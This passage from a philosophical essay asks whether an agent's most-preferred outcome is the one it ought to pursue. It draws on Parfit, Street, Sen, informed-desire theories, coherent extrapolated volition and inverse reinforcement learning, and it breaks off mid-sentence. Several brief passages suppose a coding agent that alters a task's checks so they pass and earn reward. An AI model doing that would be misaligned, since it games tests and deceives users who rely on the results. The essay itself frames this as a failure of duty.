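Moore also argued against the definition itself. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", asking whether something we desire to desire is good would be as trivial as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought that this question, and the equivalent one for any other definition of this kind, remains open. The same test works for "ought". Someone who knows that a smoker most prefers another cigarette can still wonder whether the smoker ought to have it, without being confused about what any word means. So "ought to pursue" doesn't seem to mean "most prefers".

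The usual reply is that two terms can name the same property without our knowing it. A competent English speaker in 1700 could have doubted that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was. Perhaps being an agent's most-preferred outcome and being the outcome it ought to pursue are also the same property, and careful reflection could reveal this.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes Moore to have shown that the properties are different, but it doesn't support the definition, because chemists didn't discover that water is H₂O by consulting the meaning of "water". Many subjectivists don't need the definition. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, notes that Parfit sometimes reads Williams and John Rawls as offering disguised definitions, but Sobel defends subjectivism as a substantive theory of what gives us reasons.

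The identity claim can therefore be read as a discovered identity, like that of water and H₂O, which falls between a definition and a reliable match. A discovered identity doesn't follow from the meanings of words, but it has no exceptions, so one glass of water that wasn't H₂O would refute it. One clear case of an agent that ought not to pursue what it most prefers would likewise refute the identity claim, whether that claim is read as a discovered identity or as a definition.

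### Petrol, radios and Tuesdays

In an easy case from Williams himself, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He wants to mix the contents with tonic and drink them, but he ought not to. This refutes the crudest definition, that people ought to do whatever they are set on doing. It refutes little else, because the man ranks drinking petrol near the bottom of the possible outcomes and is mistaken about what his action will bring about.

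Some false beliefs do affect the ranking. A man who wrongly thinks his brother cheated him may want revenge more than anything else. Subjectivists can accept that he ought not to take revenge. Hume allowed that a passion can be unreasonable when it rests on a false supposition, and many later subjectivists appeal to what people would want if they knew the facts. But a subjectivist who says this concedes that the outcome an agent most prefers now may not be the one it ought to pursue.

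The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he has no objection to silence. He is simply in a state that disposes him to turn radios on, and Quinn thought this state gives him no reason to do it. Parfit borrows a different example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, the desire for there to be parsley on the moon. Parfit calls this an excellent whim because someone might just like the idea, whereas Quinn's man doesn't even like the idea of a room full of playing radios.

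Subjectivists can reply that a bare disposition isn't a real desire, since someone who wants a thing usually takes pleasure in the thought of it or sees something attractive in it. This is plausible for people, but anyone who ascribes preferences to a machine merely because a ranking describes its choices can't give this reply, since a ranking also describes the radio man's choices perfectly. If having preferences means only that a ranking describes one's choices, Quinn's case refutes both the definition and the discovered identity. A man's or machine's long record of consistent choices wouldn't show that there was any reason to make them.

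In Parfit's best-known case, a man cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and he cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. Offered a painful operation next Tuesday or a much less painful one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt him more and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit says that this pattern of concern is irrational, since the man prefers the worse of two pains because it falls on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it.

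Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pleasure or pain on future Tuesdays. When this man plans his future, he can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because his utility function can leave out what he will feel on those days. He is also fully informed, so more facts won't change his mind. If Parfit is right that the man's preferences are irrational, then even an informed and consistent agent's most-desired outcome can differ from the one it ought to desire. In that case, the two outcomes are not the same by definition, and we could not discover that they are always the same.

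The case can't refute the claim that the two reliably match, because nobody is like this. Parfit admits that, and he turns to progressively more realistic cases. He imagines a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away, and who would therefore choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven. Real people often put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. In 1984 Parfit allowed that caring less about more distant pain is perhaps defensible, but in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) he says that an ordeal's being further off is no reason to postpone it. If the later view is right, what people prefer often differs from what they ought to prefer, at least where pain and delay are concerned. Someone who thinks a little impatience is reasonable will find far fewer examples.

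### Sour grapes and the smaller apple

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about preferences that shrink in this way to fit what is attainable, without the person noticing. If John were away every weekend for a year, Alice might come to think him dull. Her most-preferred attainable outcome would still be the visit to her parents, but now she would choose it even if John came home.

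Someone who accepts the definition can say that the fox no longer has any reason to pursue the grapes. But Elster's cases count against the claim that preferences reliably match the standard. That claim needs a process that keeps preferences in line with the standard, and Elster describes one that keeps them in line with opportunities instead. A girl who grows up with no prospect of going to school may come not to want to go. Her not wanting to go would be a poor argument that school would do her no good, and a worse one if made by the people who had kept her out.

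Not every adjustment is a mistake, though. Elster distinguishes the fox from a person who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, and from one who tries several ways of life and learns which suits her. An injured runner who takes up swimming may come to love it for good reasons. If a preference formed under a constraint, that is a reason to check it, but not enough to show that it is mistaken.

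Amartya Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) concerns people who know what they prefer and act against it. He separates sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if the thought of someone being tortured makes you feel ill and you try to stop the torture. You act from commitment if the thought doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

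Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," he says. The second boy asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. The first boy's annoyance suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of good manners. The second boy would have a point if the first liked small apples or enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one.

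If "prefers" means roughly "would most enjoy having", the boy most prefers the large apple but, if manners matter, ought to leave it. This case of commitment refutes both the claim that the most-preferred outcome is by definition the one an agent ought to pursue and the claim that the two turn out to be the same. An economist could reply that the boy preferred, all things considered, to be polite. Parfit discusses people who similarly define self-interest so that everyone always pursues it, and he says this makes their claim trivial. Here the move is worse than trivial, because if an agent's most-preferred outcome is by definition whatever it chooses, and that is also what it ought to pursue, then nobody ever chooses what they ought not to.

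Commitment differs from self-sacrifice that someone wants to make. In another of Parfit's examples, a man chooses a painful death to save several strangers. He could have lived on without remorse and had a life well worth living, but he cares more about their survival than his own. He gets his most-preferred outcome, and it is worse for him. The identity claim therefore fails in the prudential sense of "ought", even though his choice is morally admirable.

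### In defence of eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. She calls agents like him "ideally coherent eccentrics" because their values are bizarre but fit together perfectly. Walden quotes her view that an agent's reasons depend on the contingent values it starts from, and explains that someone who coherently doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays therefore has no reason to avoid that pain.

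Street thinks Parfit's verdict is less convincing once we imagine the man in detail. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she interprets the case in two ways. On the first interpretation, his preferences change at midnight, as Parfit's original description implies. His earlier self then schemes to make his Tuesday self suffer, while his Tuesday self tries to escape. This looks more like one person wronging another than one person being irrational. On the second, the man, called Indy, remains indifferent on Tuesdays. He experiences Tuesday's pain with something like the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer, and scheduling operations for Tuesdays is sensible.

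The article objects that Indy's preferences follow a difference in how pain feels, which only happens to coincide with the day of the week. It proposes a test that removes this difference. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, with a machine supplying the whole experience either way. On Tuesday, the machine will also make him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as the man Parfit described.

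This means Street can't use her most reassuring description of the case, but she doesn't have to give up her theory. She can accept that a coherent eccentric would choose Tuesday, agree that we would find him baffling, and ask what mistake he has made. Parfit answers that he prefers agony for no reason, but Street's theory implies that only his own values could give him a reason. Each side is then relying on an intuition that the other doesn't share.

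Another eccentric, an ideally coherent Caligula, is harder to tolerate. He most wants to torture people and has no other value that counts against it. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), Street responds partly by asking us to set aside our intuitions about strictly moral reasons, which may differ from a person's overall reasons. If that is her view, she can say that Caligula's torture is morally wrong while denying that he has overall reason to stop. The identity claim would then be false for the moral sense of "ought", even on her view.

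Williams made a similar allowance. He was willing to call such a man cruel or selfish, but he thought that people who insist the man has a reason to change, regardless of what he cares about, really want to accuse him of irrationality. Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, cites this passage as an example of philosophers confusing rationality with normativity. If we distinguish them, a man can be perfectly rational and still fail to do what he ought.

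Sobel defends subjectivism with a more conciliatory strategy. Parfit later argued that subjectivism is false because it can't account for the reason everyone has now to avoid future agony. Sobel agrees that we have this reason but thinks subjectivists can account for it. Parfit understands agony as a sensation that the person intensely dislikes, and he says that a dislike isn't a desire. Sobel replies that Parfit has shown only that dislikes differ from one kind of desire, the desire to be or not to be in a state one likes or dislikes. Dislikes could still be desires of another kind, and they would be especially authoritative ones, because nobody is better informed about a taste or a pain than the person having it.

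Parfit also says that subjectivists can count only the desires a person has now, or would have now after informed deliberation. Subjectivists disagree about this. *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring* (Shemmer, 2020) describes one camp that treats only current desires as fundamental sources of reasons and another that also includes future ones. Counting future desires gives subjectivists an easy reply to Parfit, but it doesn't support the identity claim. If the man's future dislike of next Tuesday's pain gives him a reason today, he ought to choose Wednesday, which is not what he most prefers today. Shemmer counts only current desires, but even he grants that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation.

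### A standard that leaves the agent cold

Realists about reasons believe that some facts about what agents ought to pursue don't depend on what the agents want. They can therefore say that Caligula is mistaken, which many people find a relief. But they also face a problem. Suppose Quinn's man was right that everyone ought above all to keep as many radios playing as possible. If we understood the proof completely and still saw nothing appealing about keeping radios playing, could it really be true that we ought to devote our lives to it?

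Some realists say this couldn't happen, because anyone who fully understood what they ought to do would come to care about it. These realists have to explain how learning a fact could give someone a new motive if the fact didn't connect with anything that person already cared about. Their view is also in tension with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

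In the interview, Parfit instead says that beliefs about reasons don't necessarily motivate us. In an example he takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, someone so depressed that she cares about nothing can still believe that she has a reason to act, because she will regret it later if she doesn't. Realists can add that most people have a standing desire to do whatever they believe they have reason to do, which could explain why such beliefs usually lead to action. As for Mackie's worry, Parfit thinks that if reasons for caring are too strange to exist, so are reasons for believing, and we might as well give up science.

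The case of the depressed woman does show that someone can believe she has a reason without being moved by it. But she is cut off from concerns that she used to have and may have again, and a subjectivist could explain her reason by her later regret. The radio standard, by contrast, would never move anyone. Parfit's position allows for such a standard but doesn't make it any easier to believe in.

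Even so, an agent's indifference to a standard doesn't show that the outcome it most prefers is the one it ought to pursue. Burglary is still illegal when the burglar has no interest in the law. Likewise, the coding agent still has a duty to its user when altering the checks earns more reward. The agent lacks a motive to do its duty, and its designers can try to give it one.

### Human values and goodness

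In the LessWrong post *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth (2025) argues that people who discuss AI shouldn't define goodness as human values or the other way round. To find out what we value, he says, we should imagine things and notice which of them feel "yummy", meaning that they fill us with yearning. His own examples include a mathematical theory of minds and a great night of dancing. We learn about goodness instead from parents, teachers, religious leaders and films, which tell us to share our toys and not to steal. In practice, he says, our shared concept of goodness consists of whatever people tell one another to value.

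The outcome an agent most desires and the one it ought to desire overlap, most of all in love, but they often conflict. Wentworth's main example is a gay man in a society that condemns his attraction to men. The condemnation does little to change the attraction and mostly adds shame. Wentworth also warns against rejecting conventional goodness entirely. He imagines Albert, who follows whatever feels "yummy" at the moment and may end up friendless, broke or in prison. Wentworth advises keeping the parts of goodness that serve one's own and other people's values in the long term, and discarding the rest.

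Many critics who replied to the post thought it drew its categories badly. Steven Byrnes suggested that Wentworth's "values" are closer to what people ordinarily call desires. He added that people absorb some social norms so deeply that they feel like their own wishes, as when a twelve-year-old girl is thrilled by a fashion she picked up from older teenagers. Wentworth accepted that such a wish can be a true part of her values if the thrill is real. Another commenter said he valued helping sick friends but felt no yearning when he thought about delivering their groceries, which mostly seemed annoying. He is in much the same position as Sen's boy with the apples, and Wentworth's test would leave out something he values on reflection.

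One critic pointed out that the test also can't distinguish the gay man from a heroin addict who hates his addiction, since both yearn for something their society condemns. The critic thought the addict is right that he doesn't want to want heroin, whereas the gay man, if he hates himself, is wrong about what he wants to want. Another critic asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals. Wentworth replied that the sadist might want to refrain to keep his friends. He also said that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do a lot of it. Street gives the same answer about a single person, Caligula.

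Despite its title, the post comes closer to defending the identity claim than to attacking it. It distinguishes what people yearn for from what they say is good, but both are facts about people rather than standards. Wentworth recommends that we follow our yearnings, with due regard for the long term. As one commenter complained, the post gives no reason why yearnings should have this authority. Wentworth comes closest in a reply, where he says that we have to decide what counts as evidence about value and that he would be very wary of letting social messages decide it. This matches the charitable reading of Mill and has the same weakness, because it leaves us to check one yearning against another.

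The post works better as a warning about the phrase "human values". One commenter noted that when people say AI should follow human values, they usually don't mean to include those of Hitler or a serial killer. They have already selected the values they approve of, by some unstated standard.

### What every side can accept

Realists and subjectivists can both accept that an agent's ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself create an obligation, that an agent ought not to act on a preference that rests on a false belief, and that morality or a role may require something other than what the agent most prefers. They disagree about whether the agent always has a reason to do what morality or the role requires. Someone who agrees with Mackie that there are no objective values won't think that preferences create them.

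For informed and coherent agents, the answer depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. On Parfit's view, such an agent can most prefer an outcome that it ought, all things considered, not to pursue, while on Street's view this can happen only if the agent has misunderstood its own values. Examples are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because people who disagree about the theory also disagree about the examples.

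But if each agent's reasons depend on its own values, as Street holds, then Caligula's victims have strong reason, given their values, to stop him. Wentworth takes a similar view of someone who truly wants to exploit other people. He would wish that person luck and try to prevent the exploitation. Street's theory gives an AI system's designers and users no reason to accept the system's most-preferred outcome merely because the system prefers it. Suppose that the coding agent coherently wanted only for the checks to pass. Street's view, extended to machines, would imply that the agent had no reason to leave the checks alone, and that its user had an excellent reason to lock the files.

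## Would better-informed preferences close the gap?

Williams's gin drinker and the man who wrongly thinks his brother cheated him both go wrong because they lack information. Many subjectivists deal with such cases by replacing what an agent wants with what it would want under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts. The identity claim could then survive if amended so that an agent ought to pursue the outcome it *would* most prefer under those conditions. Sobel (2009) stresses in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, for a subjectivist, these improved desires make things good for someone rather than merely indicating which things are good.

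### Four ways to improve a preference

Philosophers have proposed several versions of this repair, and a smoker whose strongest wish is for another cigarette shows how they differ.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), would have the smoker think about the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, until this no longer changes what the smoker wants. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted any desire that survives it as rational, however odd.

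In his 1986 version, Peter Railton asks what a fully informed counterpart of a person would want the actual person to pursue. This allows for the difference in their positions. A smoker who knew everything about quitting wouldn't want a leaflet on it, but he might well want his ignorant self to read one. In Railton's own example, Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller, craves milk, which would make him feel worse. His informed counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to drink clear fluids.

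Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) also relies on an idealised adviser, but Smith adds that all fully rational advisers would agree. On his view, the smoker has a reason to stop only if all of them, whatever they initially cared about, would want someone in his position to stop.

David Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is a value if we would desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. On this view, a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value smoking, even if the craving would survive Brandt's therapy. Smith doubted that a subjectivist can justify giving second-order desires this priority. If the smoker's craving is stronger than his wish to be rid of it, the subjectivist needs a reason to favor the wish.

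### What more information leaves alone

All four versions handle the petrol case, as well as Sobel's case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Better information can also add desires, since someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it until they learn how good it tastes to them. It might even help with some of Elster's cases, because a girl who has learned not to want schooling might want it again if she knew vividly what school was like.

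But Brandt's therapy would not change Caligula or the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, since neither lacks facts. If Caligula's ideal adviser shares his basic desires, the adviser will tell him how to torture people more effectively. Lewis's test excludes Caligula's desire to torture only if Caligula would rather not have it.

Because Smith expects rational advisers to converge, he can say that Caligula is mistaken. But this is a prediction about how reasoning would change people, and Caligula is described as someone it doesn't change. Jaffro objects on different grounds in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, arguing that Smith's view treats finding something morally desirable too much like seeing that it is red, when a responsible agent has to weigh many moral considerations.

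Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* handles the villain differently. It accepts that a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible needn't be making any error, but denies that this makes paperclips right. According to the entry, when we ask what is right, we are asking where our own thinking would lead if we knew more, considered more arguments and understood ourselves better. The machine's thinking would lead somewhere else, but that has no bearing on our question. For the same reason, a pill that made someone want to kill people wouldn't make killing right.

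If this is correct, the amended identity claim is false of the machine, because its most-preferred outcome would be wrong, in our sense, however well informed it became. Similarly, better information will stop the coding agent from altering the checks if it does so because it wrongly believes they are out of date, but will only help it alter them if it simply wants them to pass. So anyone who hopes to find the right objective for an AI system by idealising preferences should start with people's preferences, not the system's own.

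### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an objective of this kind for a superintelligent AI. He starts by separating a person's decision from their volition. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. To find Fred's volition on harder questions, the AI would model his mind in detail and predict what he would want after four changes:

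- He knows more, such as where the diamond is.
- He thinks faster, which also covers thinking better. Given an extra week, he might see a much simpler way to get what he wants.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that he really hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to stop hating anyone. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so it isn't part of his volition.
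- He has grown up further together with other people. The AI has to predict how people would influence one another, and not what Fred would become alone in a padded cell.

The third change works much like Lewis's desires about desires. It handles the case of Fred, who is ashamed of his hatred, but not the case of a Caligula who is happy with himself.

The AI would do this for everyone alive, and the programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky reaches this conclusion by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would want them to include all of humanity, so he thinks he should do the same. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the idea using reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles and particular judgements fit together. The AI would superpose the equilibria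 that humanity might reach and look for what has the most coherent support among them.

People's volitions will often conflict, and Yudkowsky weighs them by strength and clarity as well as by number. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to make everyone eat them. Where the AI can't predict what people would decide, it should leave their options open, and if the whole calculation is too chaotic, it should shut down safely.

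These rules are only a starting point, because the AI's first task is to find out what procedure humanity would want instead. Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of them while writing the essay, because he worried that requiring compromise would make the first procedure too hard to replace. For a similar reason, he doesn't simply let each person's volition govern that person's own life. He thinks that arrangement could never be reversed, whereas a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals.

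### When most volitions are bad

The weakness Yudkowsky takes most seriously is that most people's extrapolated preferences might be bad. If only 20% of humanity would care about fairness after extrapolation, the other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, or might vote to exclude the 20% from the procedure. He calls this a real possibility but still refuses to write a list of rights into the AI, because the programmers would then be deciding for humanity, and he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

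Yudkowsky is willing to consider a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can either approve it or switch the AI off, but can't adjust the outcome. However, good outcomes may look bad at first. He points out that the interracial marriages of 2000 would have disgusted even most abolitionists of 1800. A judge who relies on present-day preferences could therefore block moral progress. To avoid this, the judge would need some other standard, which the procedure was supposed to supply.

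Yudkowsky himself doesn't think people ought to pursue whatever the procedure recommends. He says it has "no moral authority", and that he would refuse to help people get some things even if they coherently wanted them. He defends it as a fair way to begin, since somebody has to choose a goal for the AI. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, are more pessimistic about aligning AI with human preferences, whether actual or idealised. They think the whole approach may be mistaken, because humanity's moral record suggests that following its preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

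### One adviser, many lives

In the 1990s Sobel, Connie Rosati and others also questioned whether a fully informed person is even possible, arguing that one person couldn't combine all the necessary experiences. In Sobel's example, an ideal adviser comparing all the first kisses open to you would have to know what each would be like. But after experiencing one, the adviser could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody.

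The problem is more serious for whole lives. The experience of growing up in an isolated religious community includes not knowing any other way to live, and an adviser who knows every way to live can't share that ignorance. Rosati added that what people make of information depends on their character. A timid adviser and a bold one could learn the same facts about life at sea and form different impressions of it.

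Defenders might let the adviser live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next. But to compare the lives at the end, she has to remember them all at once, and then the original problem returns. It seems better to require only accurate imagination, as Lewis does. A woman of forty can give her niece good advice about a first kiss without being able to have one herself. Accurate imagination is probably enough for most ordinary choices, but less adequate when the lives are very different and the adviser has to imagine them through her own temperament. Sobel helped to raise the objection, but in 2009 he still regarded informed-desire theories as the most plausible accounts of well-being. He accepts that they would be damaged if no adviser could accurately forecast the options.

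### The same facts in a different order

Even if one person could take in all the facts, their final preference might depend on which facts they learned first. Joan wants to leave her money to either a hospice or a children's theatre, whichever she cares about more. She begins undecided, with a concern of 5 for each, and arranges to spend a week at each. A visit adds 4 to her concern for a place if she cares about it at least as much as the other. If she cares about it less, the visit adds only 1, because someone who already favours one cause tends to be less receptive to its rival.

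| Order of visits | After the first | After the second | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice, then theatre | Hospice 9, theatre 5 | Hospice 9, theatre 6 | Hospice first |
| Theatre, then hospice | Hospice 5, theatre 9 | Hospice 6, theatre 9 | Theatre first |

Joan learns the same facts either way, and each time she ends up with no false beliefs and a consistent ranking, but the two rankings are opposites. Brandt's repetition doesn't help, because if she makes both visits again in the same order, the scores become 13 and 7, and the gap between them grows from 3 to 6.

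A defender could reply that Joan is biased and that an ideal adviser wouldn't be. If every visit added 4, both orders would end in a tie at 9. But a tie doesn't determine what Joan should do, and to reach it the defender has had to decide which ways of responding to facts count as biases. That isn't obvious, because people who fall in love with one town or one person also view the alternatives less favourably, and few of them regard this as a defect. Telling Joan about the effect of the order won't settle the matter either, because she would still have to decide whether to correct for it.

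The defender can also hope that the two possible Joans would agree after enough further reflection, and perhaps they would. Even if they don't, both would rather give the money to either charity than burn it, so idealisation can still show that burning it would be a mistake. Yudkowsky's procedure uses this kind of limited agreement by acting where volitions coincide and leaving the rest open. But the amended identity claim requires the two Joans to agree on the best outcome, and they agree only that burning the money is the worst.

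### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why subjectivists, who think that nothing is good for a person independently of desire, should want to improve people's desires. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because it makes the watch more likely to show the correct time. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a new battery would be pointless. Realists can explain in the same way why informed desires are better, since they are more likely to match what is good independently of desire. Subjectivists can't give this explanation because they don't think there is any such good to match. Enoch suspects that they choose their ideal conditions in order to get answers they already find plausible. If so, the choice relies on a view of what is good that didn't come from anyone's desires.

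Sobel replies that the point of the information is to show people what their options are really like. If the woman wants to marry her sweetheart only because she misunderstands what the marriage would be like, then in a sense that marriage isn't what she wants. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can cleanse the taster's palate, vary the order of the flavours, and keep themselves from knowing which is which, all without having a view about which flavour ought to win. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

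Sobel's reply defends accurate information well, but most proposals for idealising preferences include more than that. Knowing what an option is like doesn't make anyone calmer, kinder or free of hatred, so his reply gives no reason to extrapolate Fred without his hatred of Steve. It doesn't resolve Joan's case either. Ice-cream testers vary the order because they assume that the taster has a favourite which the order might hide, but Joan only formed a favourite through her visits.

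People also disagree about how some information should affect preferences. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without regard to moral truth. Philosophers have used such arguments against the desire for retribution and against favouring our own species. Suppose Joan learns that she cares more about people than about other animals because of how her ancestors evolved. This gives her a reason to doubt her values if she thinks they ought to match some independent truth, but if she is a subjectivist, she can reasonably answer that every value has to come from somewhere. The effect of this information on an idealised Joan therefore depends on which view of value the procedure's designers have given her.

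Yudkowsky's procedure lets people choose the conditions for themselves by extrapolating them as they would wish. But people's wishes about how to reflect can be as confused as their other wishes, and some people would rather not learn anything that might change their minds. Asking their idealised selves instead is circular. Someone brainwashed by a cult may sincerely approve of the brainwashing, so approval of a process afterwards doesn't show that the process was good. Yudkowsky allows that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each of which would be approved by its own standards. He says he wouldn't mind, as long as the result was a nice place to live. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it requires judging the results by a standard that none of the procedures supplied.

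A subjectivist can accept all this and take a more modest view. There may be no single idealised self whose preferences fix what Joan ought to do, only many possible selves whose opinions she could consult. She would be foolish to ignore them when they all warn her against something. But if she learned that long reflection would make her cruel, she could refuse to follow that version of herself without making a mistake about the facts. She would partly be deciding which of the two Joans to become when she chose between the hospice and the theatre.

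## Can observed choices show which outcome ought to be pursued?

Joan's story began with a concern of 5 for each charity, but nobody can look up such a number for a real person. An AI system meant to serve people's preferences, idealised or not, has to find out what they are, and the most plentiful evidence is what people do. Designers could leave the objective unspecified, let the system watch people choose, and have it pursue whatever they seem to be pursuing. Gabriel sees several advantages in this approach: the system could respond in real time without waiting for instructions, it could learn to avoid things that nobody wants, and welfare economists have already studied the method closely.

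For the proposal to work, people's choices have to show what they prefer, and what they prefer has to be what the system ought to pursue.

### Samuelson's shopper and Sen's guest

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without asking about their states of mind. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. Suppose basket A holds four loaves and two cheeses, and basket B holds two loaves and three cheeses. If a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, each basket costs £8. A shopper with £8 who buys A reveals that she prefers it to B.

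Samuelson also needed a condition to keep such findings consistent. His weak axiom of revealed preference requires that someone who chooses A when B is available never chooses B when A is available. Suppose that loaves then rise to £2 and cheeses fall to £1. The shopper still has £8, and she buys B for £7. A now costs £10, which she can't afford, so she hasn't broken the condition. But she would break it if loaves cost £1 and cheeses £3, and she paid £11 for B when she could have had A for £10. No single ranking that puts one basket above the other would then fit all her choices, and an economist might conclude that her tastes had changed or that she had made a mistake.

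Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. His best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, concerns a guest at a dinner table. The fruit basket holds one apple, and she can take it or take nothing. She takes nothing, out of good manners. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Write x for nothing, y for the first apple, z for the other apple, and C(S) for what she chooses from a set of options S. Then

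C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

A person who likes apples but doesn't take the last one chooses x when y is available and y when x is available, which breaks Samuelson's condition. There is nothing wrong with her choices, since she is following a rule that many parents teach, but the record of what she chose doesn't include that rule.

If a household robot stocks the basket and learns from such records, but has seen only the first choice, it will conclude that the guest would rather go without, and may stop buying apples. A person who knew about table manners would fetch another apple.

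In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She doesn't want the cocaine, but she learns something about her host from the offer, so she again has a good reason for breaking the condition.

Bossert and Suzumura think economists can accept Sen's examples and keep the theory. They add a list of the options a norm forbids in each situation, and count the guest's choices as rational if she picks the best of the remaining options. In her case, the list only forbids taking y from {x, y}, so a preference for apples explains both of her choices.

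This works well once someone has written the list, but Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limit on what it may contain, except that it must leave at least one option open in every situation. So an observer could suppose that the norm forbids everything the person didn't choose in each situation. That would explain any record of choices, even if the person were indifferent to everything. The robot therefore can't learn from the guest's choices that she likes apples unless it already knows something about manners.

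Treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different outcomes removes the guest's inconsistency, but it doesn't help much. If the description of every outcome includes what else was on offer, the same outcome never appears in two different sets of options. Samuelson's condition would then test nothing, because no choices could break it.

### Working backwards to a reward

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning applies a more elaborate version of Samuelson's idea to behaviour that unfolds over many steps. An algorithm infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward function to train behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published several such methods in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

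The algorithm starts from a description of the environment, with its states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards, and from a record of what someone did there. It then needs an assumption about how the person's behaviour depends on what she wants. The simplest is that she always acts optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows for random slips by making the probability of action a in state s proportional to

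e^(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. With β = 1, someone whose two routes to work are worth 2 and 1 to her will take the better one about 73% of the time. The algorithm reasons in the other direction. It observes the 73% and infers that the favoured route is worth 1 more than the other. Its output is a reward function for which the recorded behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. An AI system can then maximise this reward itself, perhaps more skilfully than the person did, or in places where nobody has shown it what to do.

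Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two purposes for inferring a reward from observed choices. One is to copy behavior, as when an engineer wants a robot arm to imitate an expert. The inferred reward then doesn't have to match what the expert wanted, as long as the arm moves well. The other is to learn what people prefer, which does require a match. Only this second use bears on whether an agent's most-preferred outcome is the one it ought to pursue.

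The assumption covers the person's beliefs as well as her skill. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if the model omits something relevant, people's beliefs and constraints can get mixed into the inferred reward. For example, someone who watched Williams's gin drinker and assumed he knew the bottle contained petrol would wrongly conclude that he wanted to drink petrol.

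Many reward functions fit the observed behaviour, even when that behaviour is perfectly optimal and the model of the environment is correct. One of them gives zero for everything. Every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward fits any behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but the behaviour doesn't exclude them. Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Assuming Boltzmann rationality also excludes the zero reward in most cases, since someone with nothing to gain would then choose at random, and few people do. But this reasoning depends on that assumption, because a person with nothing to gain might still behave very regularly out of habit.

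Another source of ambiguity is a shaping term. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add

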